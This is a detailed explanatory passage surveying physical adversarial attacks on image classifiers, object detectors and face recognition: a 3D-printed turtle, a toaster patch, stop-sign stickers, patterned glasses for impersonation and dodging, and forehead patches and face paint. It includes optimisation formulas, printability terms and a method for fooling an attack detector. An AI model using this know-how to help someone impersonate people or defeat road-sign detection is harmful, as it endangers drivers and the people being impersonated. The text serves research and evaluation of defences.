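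The better known of the two objects is a turtle designed to be labelled "rifle", a target the researchers picked at random. They took 100 photographs of it from different positions. Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. The second object, a baseball designed to be labelled "espresso", got that label in 59 of 100 photographs, another wrong label in 31 and the right one in 10. The classifier recognised ordinary 3D prints of both objects every time.

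Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most frequent labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". The pattern apparently gave the turtle features that the classifier associates with guns in general, rather than with one exact label.

These results cover two objects and one classifier, whose weights the researchers could access. The simulated camera distance varied very little, from 2.5 to 3.0 in the program's units, so the turtle is better evidence that the attack works across angles and lighting than across distances. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a more visible pattern, and that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker simulated.

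### The patch that turns a banana into a toaster

The turtle's pattern works only on that turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a round sticker that can go next to almost any object. They used expectation over transformation again, but averaged over different scenes as well as different views. If *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) is the picture that results from pasting patch *p* into scene *x* at location *l* after rotating and scaling it by *t*, the attacker chooses the patch that maximises

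E*ₓ,ₜ,ₗ*[ log *P*(toaster | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*)) ]

The formula does not penalise the patch for being visible. Each pixel of the patch can be any colour, and the rest of the picture is unchanged.

Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. The classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with a softmax score of 0.97. When they put the printed sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with a score of 0.99, although the banana was still in full view.

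"Adversarial Patch" describes a printed patch that makes an image classifier label a banana as a toaster. The paper attributes this to how classifiers are trained. A training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object. The patch has more concentrated toaster features than any real toaster, and they outweigh the banana's. In tests on 400 pictures for each patch size, the patch was far more effective than a same-sized photograph of a real toaster.

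A conspicuous patch also withstands camera noise and blur better than a faint perturbation does. Random errors of about 10 steps out of 255 in the camera's pixel values can hide a change of 8 steps, but they hardly affect a bright shape that differs from its surroundings by 200. Broad shapes and patches of colour also survive blur, unlike differences between single pixels.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) compares faint and obvious changes to images of stop signs. The researchers attacked Faster R-CNN, a program that locates and labels several objects in a scene. Small changes tailored to single pictures hid the stop sign in all ten test images, but the detector found all ten signs after the researchers halved the resolution and enlarged the images again. They also made a much stronger pattern that had to work across many video frames. The detector found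 the sign with this pattern in 1 of 110 images before the same treatment and in only 8 of 110 after it. Lu and colleagues suggest that faint changes work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, which are easily disturbed, while obvious ones work because the network recognises them as patterns.

The toaster patch must cover more of the picture to fool a classifier whose weights the attacker doesn't have. When Brown and colleagues tried the printed patch on Demitasse, a phone app made by another company, it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the image. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may be one reason for the limited effect. They also disguised the patch as a tie-dye peace sign, which a person might take for decoration, and it kept much of its effect.

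### Whether a moving camera defeats the attack

Road signs became the main test case because a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this variation protects the car from being fooled. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. From 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, and YOLO found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

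One attack that the researchers had made for a road-sign classifier produced coarser marks, which worked better from farther away. YOLO found 70% as many of these signs as unaltered ones from 0.5 metres, but only 23% as many from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and loses its effect at others.

They also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and was correct in the rest. They argued that a car could therefore ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

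The test had weaknesses, some of which Lu and colleagues acknowledged. Much of their attack targeted detector outputs that had nothing to do with stop signs. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unaltered signs, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Most importantly, they had optimised each altered sign for a single view. They left open whether someone could make a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

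Athalye replied within about a week. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples fail when the view changes, as the cat picture had. But when he optimised the cat picture over random changes of scale, rotation and position, it still fooled the classifier under all of them. This answered the general claim, although he had tested a digital picture on a classifier, not a road sign on a detector.

Eykholt and colleagues then tested real signs. Their method averages over photographs of a stop sign taken from different distances and angles, along with simulated changes of brightness and position. It confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign and avoids colours that a printer can't reproduce. It produced black and white stickers that look like graffiti.

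A classifier for American road signs labelled a stop sign with stickers on it "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 positions tested, which were 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The margin was sometimes small. From 5 feet and 45 degrees, the softmax scores were 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for the stop sign. In a video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The method also worked on household objects. Inception v3 labelled a microwave oven with a sticker on it a "phone" from 9 of 10 positions.

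These results did not settle the dispute, because Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. Cutting out the sign and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is never exact, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place and size each time. Eykholt and colleagues later found that less careful crops, which still contained most of the sign, weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The classifier for American signs gave a wrong label in 90% of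 cases, including the attackers' chosen label in 70%.

By December 2017, both groups had fooled detectors with printed signs. Lu and colleagues tried three patterns on a real stop sign, and only the most extreme one fooled the detector fairly reliably. Against a background of trees, Faster R-CNN detected a sign with a bright version of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an unaltered sign. Against the sky, it detected the altered sign in 22 of 24 frames at close range. At longer distances it missed the altered sign, but it also missed nearly all the unaltered signs. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign, like stickers, rarely worked.

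Eykholt's group had more success with stickers. In the video that accompanies *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), YOLO v2 detects the stickered stop sign only when the camera is close to it, probably too late for a car to brake safely. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so an attacker has to suppress the stop sign in all 1,805 boxes. The attack repeatedly lowers the highest stop-sign score in any box until it falls below the detection threshold. The researchers also added simulated changes in the sign's size, position and perspective to the average.

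| Detector and alteration | Frames with the sign missed, indoors | Frames with the sign missed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, full-size poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster made for YOLO v2 | 85.9% | 40.2% |

A changing viewpoint defeats attacks made for a single view, but not necessarily those optimised over many. Majority voting across frames would not have corrected YOLO v2's errors in the outdoor videos, because the detector missed the altered signs in most frames. Voting would have worked for Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to make the poster. A car that stops after a few detections might have been safe with either detector. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on real autonomous vehicles to later work, and all the detectors in this exchange date from 2017 or earlier, so the percentages can't be applied to current cars.

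### Faint changes that survive printing

The attacks that worked on printed road signs all used visible patterns. Lu and colleagues could make a detector miss a stop sign in a single image file with small changes, but they needed large changes to fool it across many views. Later work suggests that faint printed changes can fool classifiers if the attacker accounts for the printer.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin and colleagues' printing test with six pictures and 113 photographs taken with an iPhone 13 Pro. Ordinary attacks with one or many gradient steps failed, and the classifier labelled the printed pictures correctly. The researchers identify the printer's distortions as the main obstacle.

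They then used a technique called the straight-through estimator. The attacker applies the distortion when calculating the loss, but treats it as if it changed nothing when calculating the gradient. This helps when the distortion is too irregular to have a useful gradient. With this addition, the same attacks often reduced the classifier's accuracy on the photographs to zero. As in the 2016 test, software used printed markers to straighten and crop each photograph, so the result applies to printing and photographing a flat picture, not to a camera that moves around an object.

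## Printed glasses that make one face match another

Someone trying to fool a face recognition system in person can usually change only a small part of their appearance, because a guard or passer-by would notice a painted face. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because many people wear them and an ordinary printer can put a pattern on the frames. They wanted a disguise that nobody nearby would notice and that would let the wearer blame a wrong identification on chance. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition systems, treats their 2016 study as the foundation for later physical attacks on face recognition.

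### The three networks

Sharif and colleagues attacked three networks, each of which picks a name from a fixed list. The largest was an existing network that recognizes 2,622 celebrities. It was 98.95% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face photographs. Its list didn't include any of the researchers, so they attacked it only with altered image files.

For tests with real glasses, the researchers trained two smaller networks that reused most of its layers. The ten-person network could recognize five people from their laboratory and five actors: Aaron Eckhart, Brad Pitt, Clive Owen, Drew Barrymore and Milla Jovovich. The other could recognize 140 celebrities and three of the researchers, and it correctly identified 96.75% of the test pictures. The same three researchers wore the glasses. They were a 41-year-old white man, a 24-year-old South Asian woman and a 24-year-old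 Middle Eastern man.

These were white-box attacks, since the researchers had the weights of all three networks.

### Designing the frames

The frames are thick and wide, covering about 6.5% of the aligned face picture, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. The program starts with frames of a single colour, such as yellow, and pastes them onto a photograph of the wearer. It then uses the gradient to change only the frames' colours, lowering the loss for the target's name or, for dodging, raising the loss for the wearer's own name. In each round it also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the nose.

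To design glasses that would work in front of a camera, Sharif and colleagues minimised a sum of three terms:

Σ*ₓ* loss(*x* + *δ*, *l*) + 0.15 × TV(*δ*) + 0.25 × NPS(*δ*)

Here *x* runs over a set of photographs of the wearer, *δ* is the pattern on the frames and *l* is the target's name.

The first term adds up the classification loss over all the photographs, which favours a pattern that still works when the wearer's pose and expression change a little. Expectation over transformation, published a year later, uses the same principle but relies mainly on simulated views. The first term depends on the target only through the network's score for their name, so an attacker who has the weights doesn't need a picture of the target.

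TV stands for total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next. If *δᵢⱼ* is the value in row *i* and column *j*, then

TV(*δ*) = Σ*ᵢⱼ* √((*δᵢⱼ* − *δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ*)² + (*δᵢⱼ* − *δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁*)²)

In a checkerboard of zeros and ones, each pixel differs by 1 from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, so it adds √2, or about 1.41, to the total variation. In a gentle gradient where neighbours differ by 0.01, each pixel adds about 0.014. A pattern with low total variation looks more natural, because colours on real objects tend to change gradually. It also photographs better, because cameras record extreme differences between neighbouring pixels poorly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also cites this camera limitation as a reason for using total variation in printed patches, and adds that printers reproduce such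 fine detail badly.

NPS is the non-printability score, which is high for colours that the printer can't produce. For one pixel with colour *p*, it is the product of the distances between *p* and every colour *q* in a set of printable colours:

NPS(*p*) = |*p* − *q*₁| × |*p* − *q*₂| × … × |*p* − *qₙ*|

The score for the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.2 would score 0 × 0.6 = 0, a pixel of 0.25 would score 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the score multiplies the distances, a pixel needs to be close to only one printable colour to get a low score.

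Sharif and colleagues found the printable colours by printing a palette that covered a fifth of the colour range and photographing the result. The photograph contained more than 10,000 colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computing time. They also recorded how each requested colour came out in print. For each pixel of the final pattern, they then requested the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

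The 2016 study based its non-printability score on measurements of its own printer, although reducing them to 30 colours lost most of the detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) is therefore not quite fair to the study when it criticises the score for relying on a fixed palette instead of measurements of the printer in use. Both terms are still used, for example in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), which trains patches to fool object detectors in unstaffed shops.

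The weights of 0.15 and 0.25 worked well, but the computation was too slow for Sharif and colleagues to try many others. With about 30 photographs, one round of adjustments took 53 seconds on a laptop, so the full 300 rounds could take over four hours. Printing a pair of glasses cost about 22 US cents.

### Tests on image files

The researchers first let the program alter the whole face in pictures of 20 people the celebrity network could recognize. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. But printing and scanning such patterns introduced an average error of 22.9, more than 13 times the size of the change, so even someone who could apply the pattern to their skin would probably not fool the system.

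They then allowed changes only to the frames and tested three pictures of each attacker:

| Network | Attackers | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,622 people | 20 | 100% | 91.67% |
| 10 people | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In one example, the celebrity network identified the actress Reese Witherspoon with a softmax score of 1. After the program pasted coloured frames onto the same photograph, the network identified her as the actor Russell Crowe.

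The 91.67% is 55 of 60 attempts. Sharif and colleagues suggest that with 2,622 people on the list, other people's classes may lie between the attacker's class and the target's. A pattern that moves the picture out of the attacker's class might then move it into one of those classes instead of the target's. They did not test this explanation.

### The glasses in front of a camera

For the physical tests, the three researchers stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. They wore no printed frames in the first session, which supplied the pictures for designing the glasses. In each of the other four, they wore glasses designed for dodging or impersonation against one of the two smaller networks. Both networks correctly identified every photograph from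 the first session.

All three wearers succeeded at dodging every time on the 143-person network. On the ten-person network, the white man succeeded in all of his photographs and the South Asian woman in 97.22% of hers, but the Middle Eastern man's first pair of glasses failed in every photograph. He was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training pictures, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. With larger frames that covered 10% of the picture, he succeeded in 80% of his photographs.

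For impersonation, the researchers drew each wearer's targets at random:

| Wearer | Target | Network | Photos labelled as the target | Photos also above the threshold | Average softmax score for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | Milla Jovovich | 10 people | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
| South Asian woman | The Middle Eastern man | 10 people | 88.00% | 75.00% | 0.75 |
| Middle Eastern man, larger frames | Clive Owen | 10 people | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
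| White man | John Malkovich | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| South Asian woman | Colin Powell | 143 people | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Middle Eastern man | Carson Daly | 143 people | 100% | 100% | 0.90 or 0.99 |

The thresholds were 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the other. For Carson Daly, a television presenter, the paper gives an average score of 0.90 in one place and 0.99 in another. The 0.99 is more plausible because every photograph in that average scored above 0.90.

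Success depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The system took one man for a woman in most of his photographs, but seldom took another man for Clive Owen, even when he wore larger frames. Sharif and colleagues think that some targets are particularly hard for some wearers, but six pairs are too few to show why. They also note that a success rate of one in six could be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. This would only work on a system without a threshold, since neither of the two weak impersonations passed the threshold in any photograph.

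The South Asian woman's 88% needs some caution too. Her target was the colleague the network seems to have associated with glasses, so any glasses might have made it more likely to identify her as him. Nobody wore ordinary frames in any of the five sessions, so the results can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of wearing glasses.

### What the 87.87% measures

In the best-known result, the man appeared as Jovovich "with 87.87 percent accuracy", according to Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair*. Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* gave the same number and also called it accuracy. The figure is the share of photographs from one session in which the network gave Jovovich a higher score than any of the other nine people. Because Jovovich was the wrong answer, the network's accuracy on these photographs was at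 most 12.13%.

The paper doesn't give the number of photographs in this session, but it was probably 33, the only whole number from 30 to 50 that fits both percentages. Truncated to two decimals, 29 out of 33 is 87.87%, and 16 out of 33 is 48.48%. The network therefore probably identified the man as Jovovich in 29 photographs, 16 of them with a score above the threshold. A single photograph would change either rate by three percentage points. All the photographs show the same man in the same glasses and room, so they are weaker evidence than 33 attempts by different people.

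This inference doesn't work for the woman who impersonated her colleague, because no single number of photographs from 30 to 50 gives both 88% and 75%. That session may therefore have had a different number.

The short list of names is another limitation, because the pattern had to raise Jovovich's score above only nine others. A longer list did not always protect the system, as the results for Malkovich and Daly show, but even 143 names is far fewer than the millions in a large gallery. Sharif and colleagues also acknowledge that light and distance would vary much more for a street camera than they did in their room.

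Both press reports also wrongly say that the researchers used about 40 pictures of each person to make the glasses. The researchers used those pictures to train the networks. Nextgov also describes the person who passed for Malkovich as a 40-year-old white woman, but that person was the 41-year-old man who had passed for Jovovich.

### Tests on a commercial service and a face detector

Sharif and colleagues also tested black-box attacks on Face++, a commercial face recognition service. They used the service to train a recogniser for the same ten people as before. For each picture they submitted, Face++ returned the three most likely names and their confidence scores.

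The researchers tried four impersonations, two of which they chose because they were difficult, and ran each three times. All 12 runs succeeded. The average number of queries per impersonation ranged from 25 to 134, and the service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. A limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop an attack like this.

Dodging was even easier. Glasses with random colours immediately worked on several pictures, so dodging this recogniser is weak evidence that a pattern was well designed.

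For this test, the researchers edited the glasses onto photographs and never wore them in front of a camera. Nextgov mentions this limitation but also links the result to the payment service of the Chinese company Alibaba, which used Face++. The researchers tested a ten-person recogniser they had set up themselves and didn't examine Alibaba's checks. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), who tested disguises in real life, conclude that altered image files work well as attacks but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

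In a separate digital test, Sharif and colleagues altered pictures of faces so that the Viola-Jones face detector, which many systems used at the time, would not detect them. This worked for 19 of 20 people, but the changes were often easy to see. When they added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig or a winter hat before altering the face, it worked for all 20, and the average change per pixel, added up over its three colour values, fell from 16.06 to 3.01.

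### A network that designs the frames

The 2016 method penalises abrupt colour changes, but a smooth pattern can still look nothing like glasses that someone would buy. It is hard to write a formula for "looks like ordinary glasses", so Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, used examples of real glasses instead. They trained a network, called the generator, to design frames that resemble real ones and also fool a face recognition network.

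The researchers collected 26,520 images by searching for glasses and kept the 8,340 that showed unworn glasses on a white background. They transferred the colours and textures from each image to frames of one fixed shape, twice per image, which gave them 16,680 training examples. To keep the colours printable, they printed and photographed all 16.8 million combinations of red, green and blue values, then moved each colour in the examples to the nearest one within the photographed range.

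The method uses three networks:

- The generator turns a list of 25 random numbers into a picture of frames.
- The discriminator receives real and generated frames and learns to tell them apart.
- The face recognition network identifies a photograph with the generated frames pasted onto it. Its weights stay fixed.

The generator and the discriminator first train against each other, without the face recognition network, until the generator's designs look realistic. In the second stage, each update of the generator combines two directions of change, one that makes the discriminator more likely to accept the frames as real and one that makes the face recognition network more likely to give the wrong answer the attacker wants. The researchers scaled the two directions to the same length and weighted them 0.25 and 0.75.

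For impersonation, the second direction increases the target's softmax score minus the sum of everyone else's scores. Since all the scores sum to 1, this difference equals twice the target's score minus 1, so a target score of 0.9 gives 0.8. Training stops once the face recognition network gives the desired wrong answer, and it never runs for more than one pass through the examples because longer training produced odd-looking frames.

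The same generator produces different designs from different random numbers, so an attacker can choose among many pairs of glasses. The 2016 method produces a single pattern per run.

### Ordinary glasses as a control

Sharif and colleagues tested the generator on four new networks. They built two on the earlier study's celebrity network, which uses a design known as VGG, and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network for phones and similar devices. Each design had one version for 10 people and one for 143.

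This time the researchers also tested ordinary glasses. They pasted designs from the first stage of training, before the generator was trained to fool the networks, onto test pictures. The 143-person VGG network misidentified 26.87% of them, and the ten-person version misidentified 7.81%. The researchers suspected that some people never wore glasses in the training pictures, so they retrained the networks with ordinary glasses added to many of those pictures. The error rate then fell to 4.6% or less. On the OpenFace networks, it was still 14% and 22% after similar retraining.

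Ordinary glasses produced a chosen wrong name at most about 1% of the time on any of the four networks, so an impersonation rate far above that must come from the pattern. Part of the dodging on OpenFace, however, may come from the glasses alone. The same may be true of some of the earlier dodging results, because the 2016 networks had no such retraining.

### Digital results and a defeated detector

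In the digital tests, the generator's glasses always succeeded at dodging. An impersonation counted only if the target's softmax score exceeded 0.92. The glasses met that threshold every time on the two ten-person networks, 88% of the time on the larger VGG network and 90% of the time on the larger OpenFace network.

The 2016 method did about as well, with impersonation rates of 88% to 100%, when the researchers dropped its requirements for smooth and printable colours. Projected gradient descent, which they limited to a maximum change of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, reached only 3% to 13%. An attacker who can alter only the frames seems to need much stronger colour changes than one who can alter the whole picture.

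Sharif and colleagues also trained a detector, a separate network that examined the numbers in a middle layer of the VGG network to decide whether a picture was an adversarial example. On pictures of 20 people who were not in its training data, it detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The researchers then used their knowledge of the detector to train the glasses generator to fool it as well as the face recognition network. Dodging still succeeded every time, as did impersonation on the ten-person network, while impersonation on the 143-person network succeeded in 90% of cases.

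The glasses can also work for people whose photographs the attacker never used. The researchers trained generators on photographs of 100 people and selected 10 designs. With at least one of these designs, 92% of the remaining people could dodge the 143-person VGG network, and 94% could dodge the matching OpenFace network. When the researchers used photographs of only five people and selected five designs, more than half of the others could still dodge either network. They tested these shared designs only on image files.

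### The second set of worn tests

Three researchers again wore the glasses, this time with the patterns attached to 3D-printed frames. They moved their heads up and down, side to side and in a circle while a camera filmed them. Each test used about 75 stills from the video. The researchers also made glasses with the 2016 method for comparison.

For dodging, the generator's glasses succeeded in 97% of stills on average, compared with 67% for the older method. The impersonation results below are averages over the three wearers, calculated from the published figures:

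| Network | Generator: stills labelled as the target | Generator: stills also above the threshold | 2016 method: stills labelled as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 96% | 57% | 54% |
| VGG, 143 people | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 64% | 58% | 37% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 71% | 21% | 32% |

Across all 12 combinations of wearer and network, the generator averages 68% and the 2016 method averages 31%. With the threshold, the generator's average falls to 37%, and in four of the 12 combinations no still image passes.

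These averages somewhat overstate the generator's performance. When an impersonation failed, usually because the pattern contained extreme colours that the printer couldn't reproduce, the researchers drew another target at random and tried again. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results, and the 68% excludes the ten failures. The comparison with the older method also uses the final 12 targets, which the researchers had kept because the generator did better on them than on those they dropped.

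The man who had passed for Milla Jovovich in 2016 happened to get her again as his second target on the ten-person VGG network. The new glasses made the network identify him as her in 88% of stills, almost the same rate as before, but none of those stills passed the new threshold of 0.92. Glasses made with the 2016 method worked in 63% of stills. That lower rate isn't surprising, because the network had now been trained on many pictures of people in glasses and he moved his head more than before.

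The researchers then used a lamp and a dimmer to vary the light from about as dim as a corridor with low lighting to as bright as a well-lit shop. They designed the glasses for this test using a model of how the printed colours change with the light. Dodging succeeded in 96% of stills and impersonation in 61%. When one wearer tried dodging with glasses designed without the model, his average success rate fell from 88% to 40%. The wearers kept their heads still in this test, and the distance to the camera was fixed in all the tests, so no test combined changes in pose, light and distance.

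To see which conditions mattered most, Sharif and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the stills. On the VGG networks, each degree that the wearer turned their head up, down or sideways lowered the odds of success by about 6%, so at 10 degrees the odds were little more than half of those for someone facing the camera. On the OpenFace networks, however, tilting the head up or down made success more likely. On all the networks, the odds of success with the least printable colours tested were about a third of those with the most printable, which supports the 2016 decision to include a non-printability score.

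The worn glasses were much less reliable on networks they weren't designed for. When both networks recognized ten people, 44% of the stills that dodged the VGG network also dodged the OpenFace network, and when both recognized 143 people, 52% did. Of the stills that dodged OpenFace, 28% also dodged VGG with ten people and 20% with 143. Some of the transfer to OpenFace may again be due to its trouble with ordinary glasses. The researchers didn't report whether impersonation transfers. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still describes making attacks with glasses and stickers work in real-world scenarios as challenging.

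### How natural the frames looked

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the glasses would not arouse suspicion. In their later study, 301 people in the United States each saw 15 real designs and 15 designs from one of the attacks, all on frames of the same shape, and marked each design as real or algorithm-generated.

| Designs | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real glasses | 61% |
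| Generator, for image files | 49% |
| Generator, for wearing | 45% |
| 2016 method, for image files | 31% |
| 2016 method, for wearing | 34% |

The generator's designs looked more natural than the older ones but less natural than real glasses. But an attacker could choose the most convincing designs. Participants marked the top 14% of the generator's wearable designs as real at least 60% of the time, as they did the top half of the real glasses.

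The participants saw flat pictures of frames and knew that some were artificial. A guard glancing at someone in the patterned glasses would have less reason to be suspicious, but would also see the real object, paper glued to a plastic frame, on the person's face. The study can therefore compare the designs with one another, but it can't show how often people would notice the glasses in use.

Glasses designed for more ambitious attacks looked less realistic. Participants marked 43% of the digital designs as real when the designs had to fool the attack detector, compared with 49% when they didn't. The share was 38% for designs meant to let many people dodge recognition and 52% for designs made for a single person.

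## Attacks on face recognition that compares faces by similarity

Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses on networks that choose a name from a list. Phones and most commercial services compare embeddings instead, so an attacker has to change how similar two embeddings are rather than make one name score higher than the others.

### Raising or lowering one similarity

Write *f*(*x*) for the embedding of the attacker's photograph *x*, and *t* for the stored photograph of the target. An impersonator looks for the pattern *δ* that maximises

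cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*t*))

He succeeds if this cosine similarity reaches the threshold *τ*. A dodger works with his own stored photograph, *s*, and minimises

cos(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*s*))

The attacker succeeds if the similarity falls below *τ*. If he has the network's weights, he can follow the gradient of the similarity, as he would with a softmax score.

A pattern that someone will wear has to work in more than one photograph. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a dodging patch for the forehead from two photographs of the same person. They pasted the patch onto each photograph, compared both patched versions with both originals, and minimised the sum of the four similarities.

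To impersonate someone on a system that compares faces by similarity, an attacker needs a photograph of the target or the target's embedding. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can target a person without either, because some of the weights are specific to that person. An embedding network has no such weights for people who enrol after it is trained.

The threshold also matters more, because the attacker can look more like the target than like anyone else and still fail.

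According to Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, many systems accept two faces as the same person only if the angle between their embeddings is at most about 70 degrees, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.34. The invented figures below compare that threshold with a stricter one of 0.50, or 60 degrees:

| Attacker | Similarity before | Similarity with the pattern | Threshold 0.34 | Threshold 0.50 |
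|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator, compared with the target | 0.05 | 0.40 | Accepted, so the attack succeeds | Rejected, so it fails |
| Dodger, compared with his own photograph | 0.70 | 0.42 | Recognised, so the attack fails | Not recognised, so it succeeds |

A stricter similarity threshold makes it harder to impersonate someone but easier to avoid being recognized. A phone with a high threshold is hard to unlock with someone else's face, but a fairly small change to the owner's face may lock the owner out.

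### Hats, masks, patches and paint

Researchers have tried many ways of changing the picture that reaches the camera. Most of the tests below aimed at dodging:

| Means | System attacked | Aim | How tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a hat (AdvHat) | ArcFace | Dodging | Worn | Stickers covering 10% of the picture worked better than 6% |
| Printed fabric mask | ArcFace | Dodging | Image files | Average similarity fell by 0.554 |
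| Forehead patch | ArcFace | Dodging | Worn by 10 people | 63% to 72% of video frames misidentified |
| Forehead patch made for ArcFace | FaceNet | Dodging | Worn by 10 people | 92% to 99% of video frames misidentified |
| Face paint | Ten networks | Dodging | Worn by 20 people | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
| Infrared laser in glasses | Several embedding networks | Dodging and impersonation | Worn | For example, 80% success within 8 seconds |

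*The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares AdvHat's sticker sizes. A hat has room for a larger pattern than a pair of glasses, and a larger pattern can make an attack succeed much more often. In another sticker attack that the paper cites, increasing the covered area from 0.5% to 2.5% of the picture raised the success rate from 10% to 90.32%.

The mask figure comes from Kaznacheev and colleagues' summary of an earlier attack, Adversarial Mask. Subtracting 0.554 from the dodger's 0.70 in the example above would leave about 0.15, well below both thresholds. Kaznacheev and colleagues also report that the mask reduced re-identification on CCTV to 3.34%. *Face De-Identification* says masks became a natural choice for such attacks when the COVID-19 pandemic made them common, and describes a later mask attack aimed at impersonation.

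Kaznacheev and colleagues' own patch is a symmetrical grey pattern. They designed it using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned for about 10,000 queries. On image files from a standard collection, the patch brought the similarity below the threshold for a match in 80.7% of cases on ArcFace and 86.4% on FaceNet.

Two controls show how much those success rates depended on the calculated pattern. A plain rectangle of the same kind succeeded in only 2.3% of cases on ArcFace and 15.9% on FaceNet, so covering the forehead explains little of the effect. A piece of another person's forehead succeeded in 5.7% of cases on ArcFace but 68.2% on FaceNet. The attack therefore needed the calculated pattern to defeat ArcFace, but often not to defeat FaceNet.

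In the physical test, ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, and moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. Kaznacheev and colleagues searched for each face in a large collection of strangers that also contained ten reference pictures of each participant. They give no comparable rates for the same people wearing a plain patch, so some of the 92% to 99% rates, particularly on FaceNet, may have had little to do with the calculated pattern.

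The patch's position also mattered. Removing the lower edge, which sat just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated the effect, while trimming the top made little difference.

AdvMakeup, an attack described in *Face De-Identification*, generates eye shadow that blends in with the face. Wang and colleagues list such make-up under both dodging and impersonation. Another attack uses lipstick for impersonation, but according to *Adversarial Camouflage*, it needs photographs of both the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a separate calculation for each wearer.

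*Adversarial Camouflage* looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that anyone could paint on to evade recognition. GPT-5.2 first added the patterns to photographs, and in these simulated pictures the best pattern reduced average accuracy across ten networks to 26.2%. The researchers then painted the same pattern on 20 people and photographed them in five poses at two distances. The networks still matched 80.2% of these pictures correctly.

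A random pattern reduced accuracy on the real faces from 99.5% to 94.9%, so most of the remaining drop came from the optimised design. With that design, accuracy fell to 48.7% and 55.3% on two versions of FaceNet but stayed above 90% on all three networks that used transformers, a newer architecture. The researchers photographed each person on one day in good, steady light, which made dodging harder than it would be on a street. Even so, the gap between 26.2% and 80.2% is a good reason not to rely on simulated make-up.

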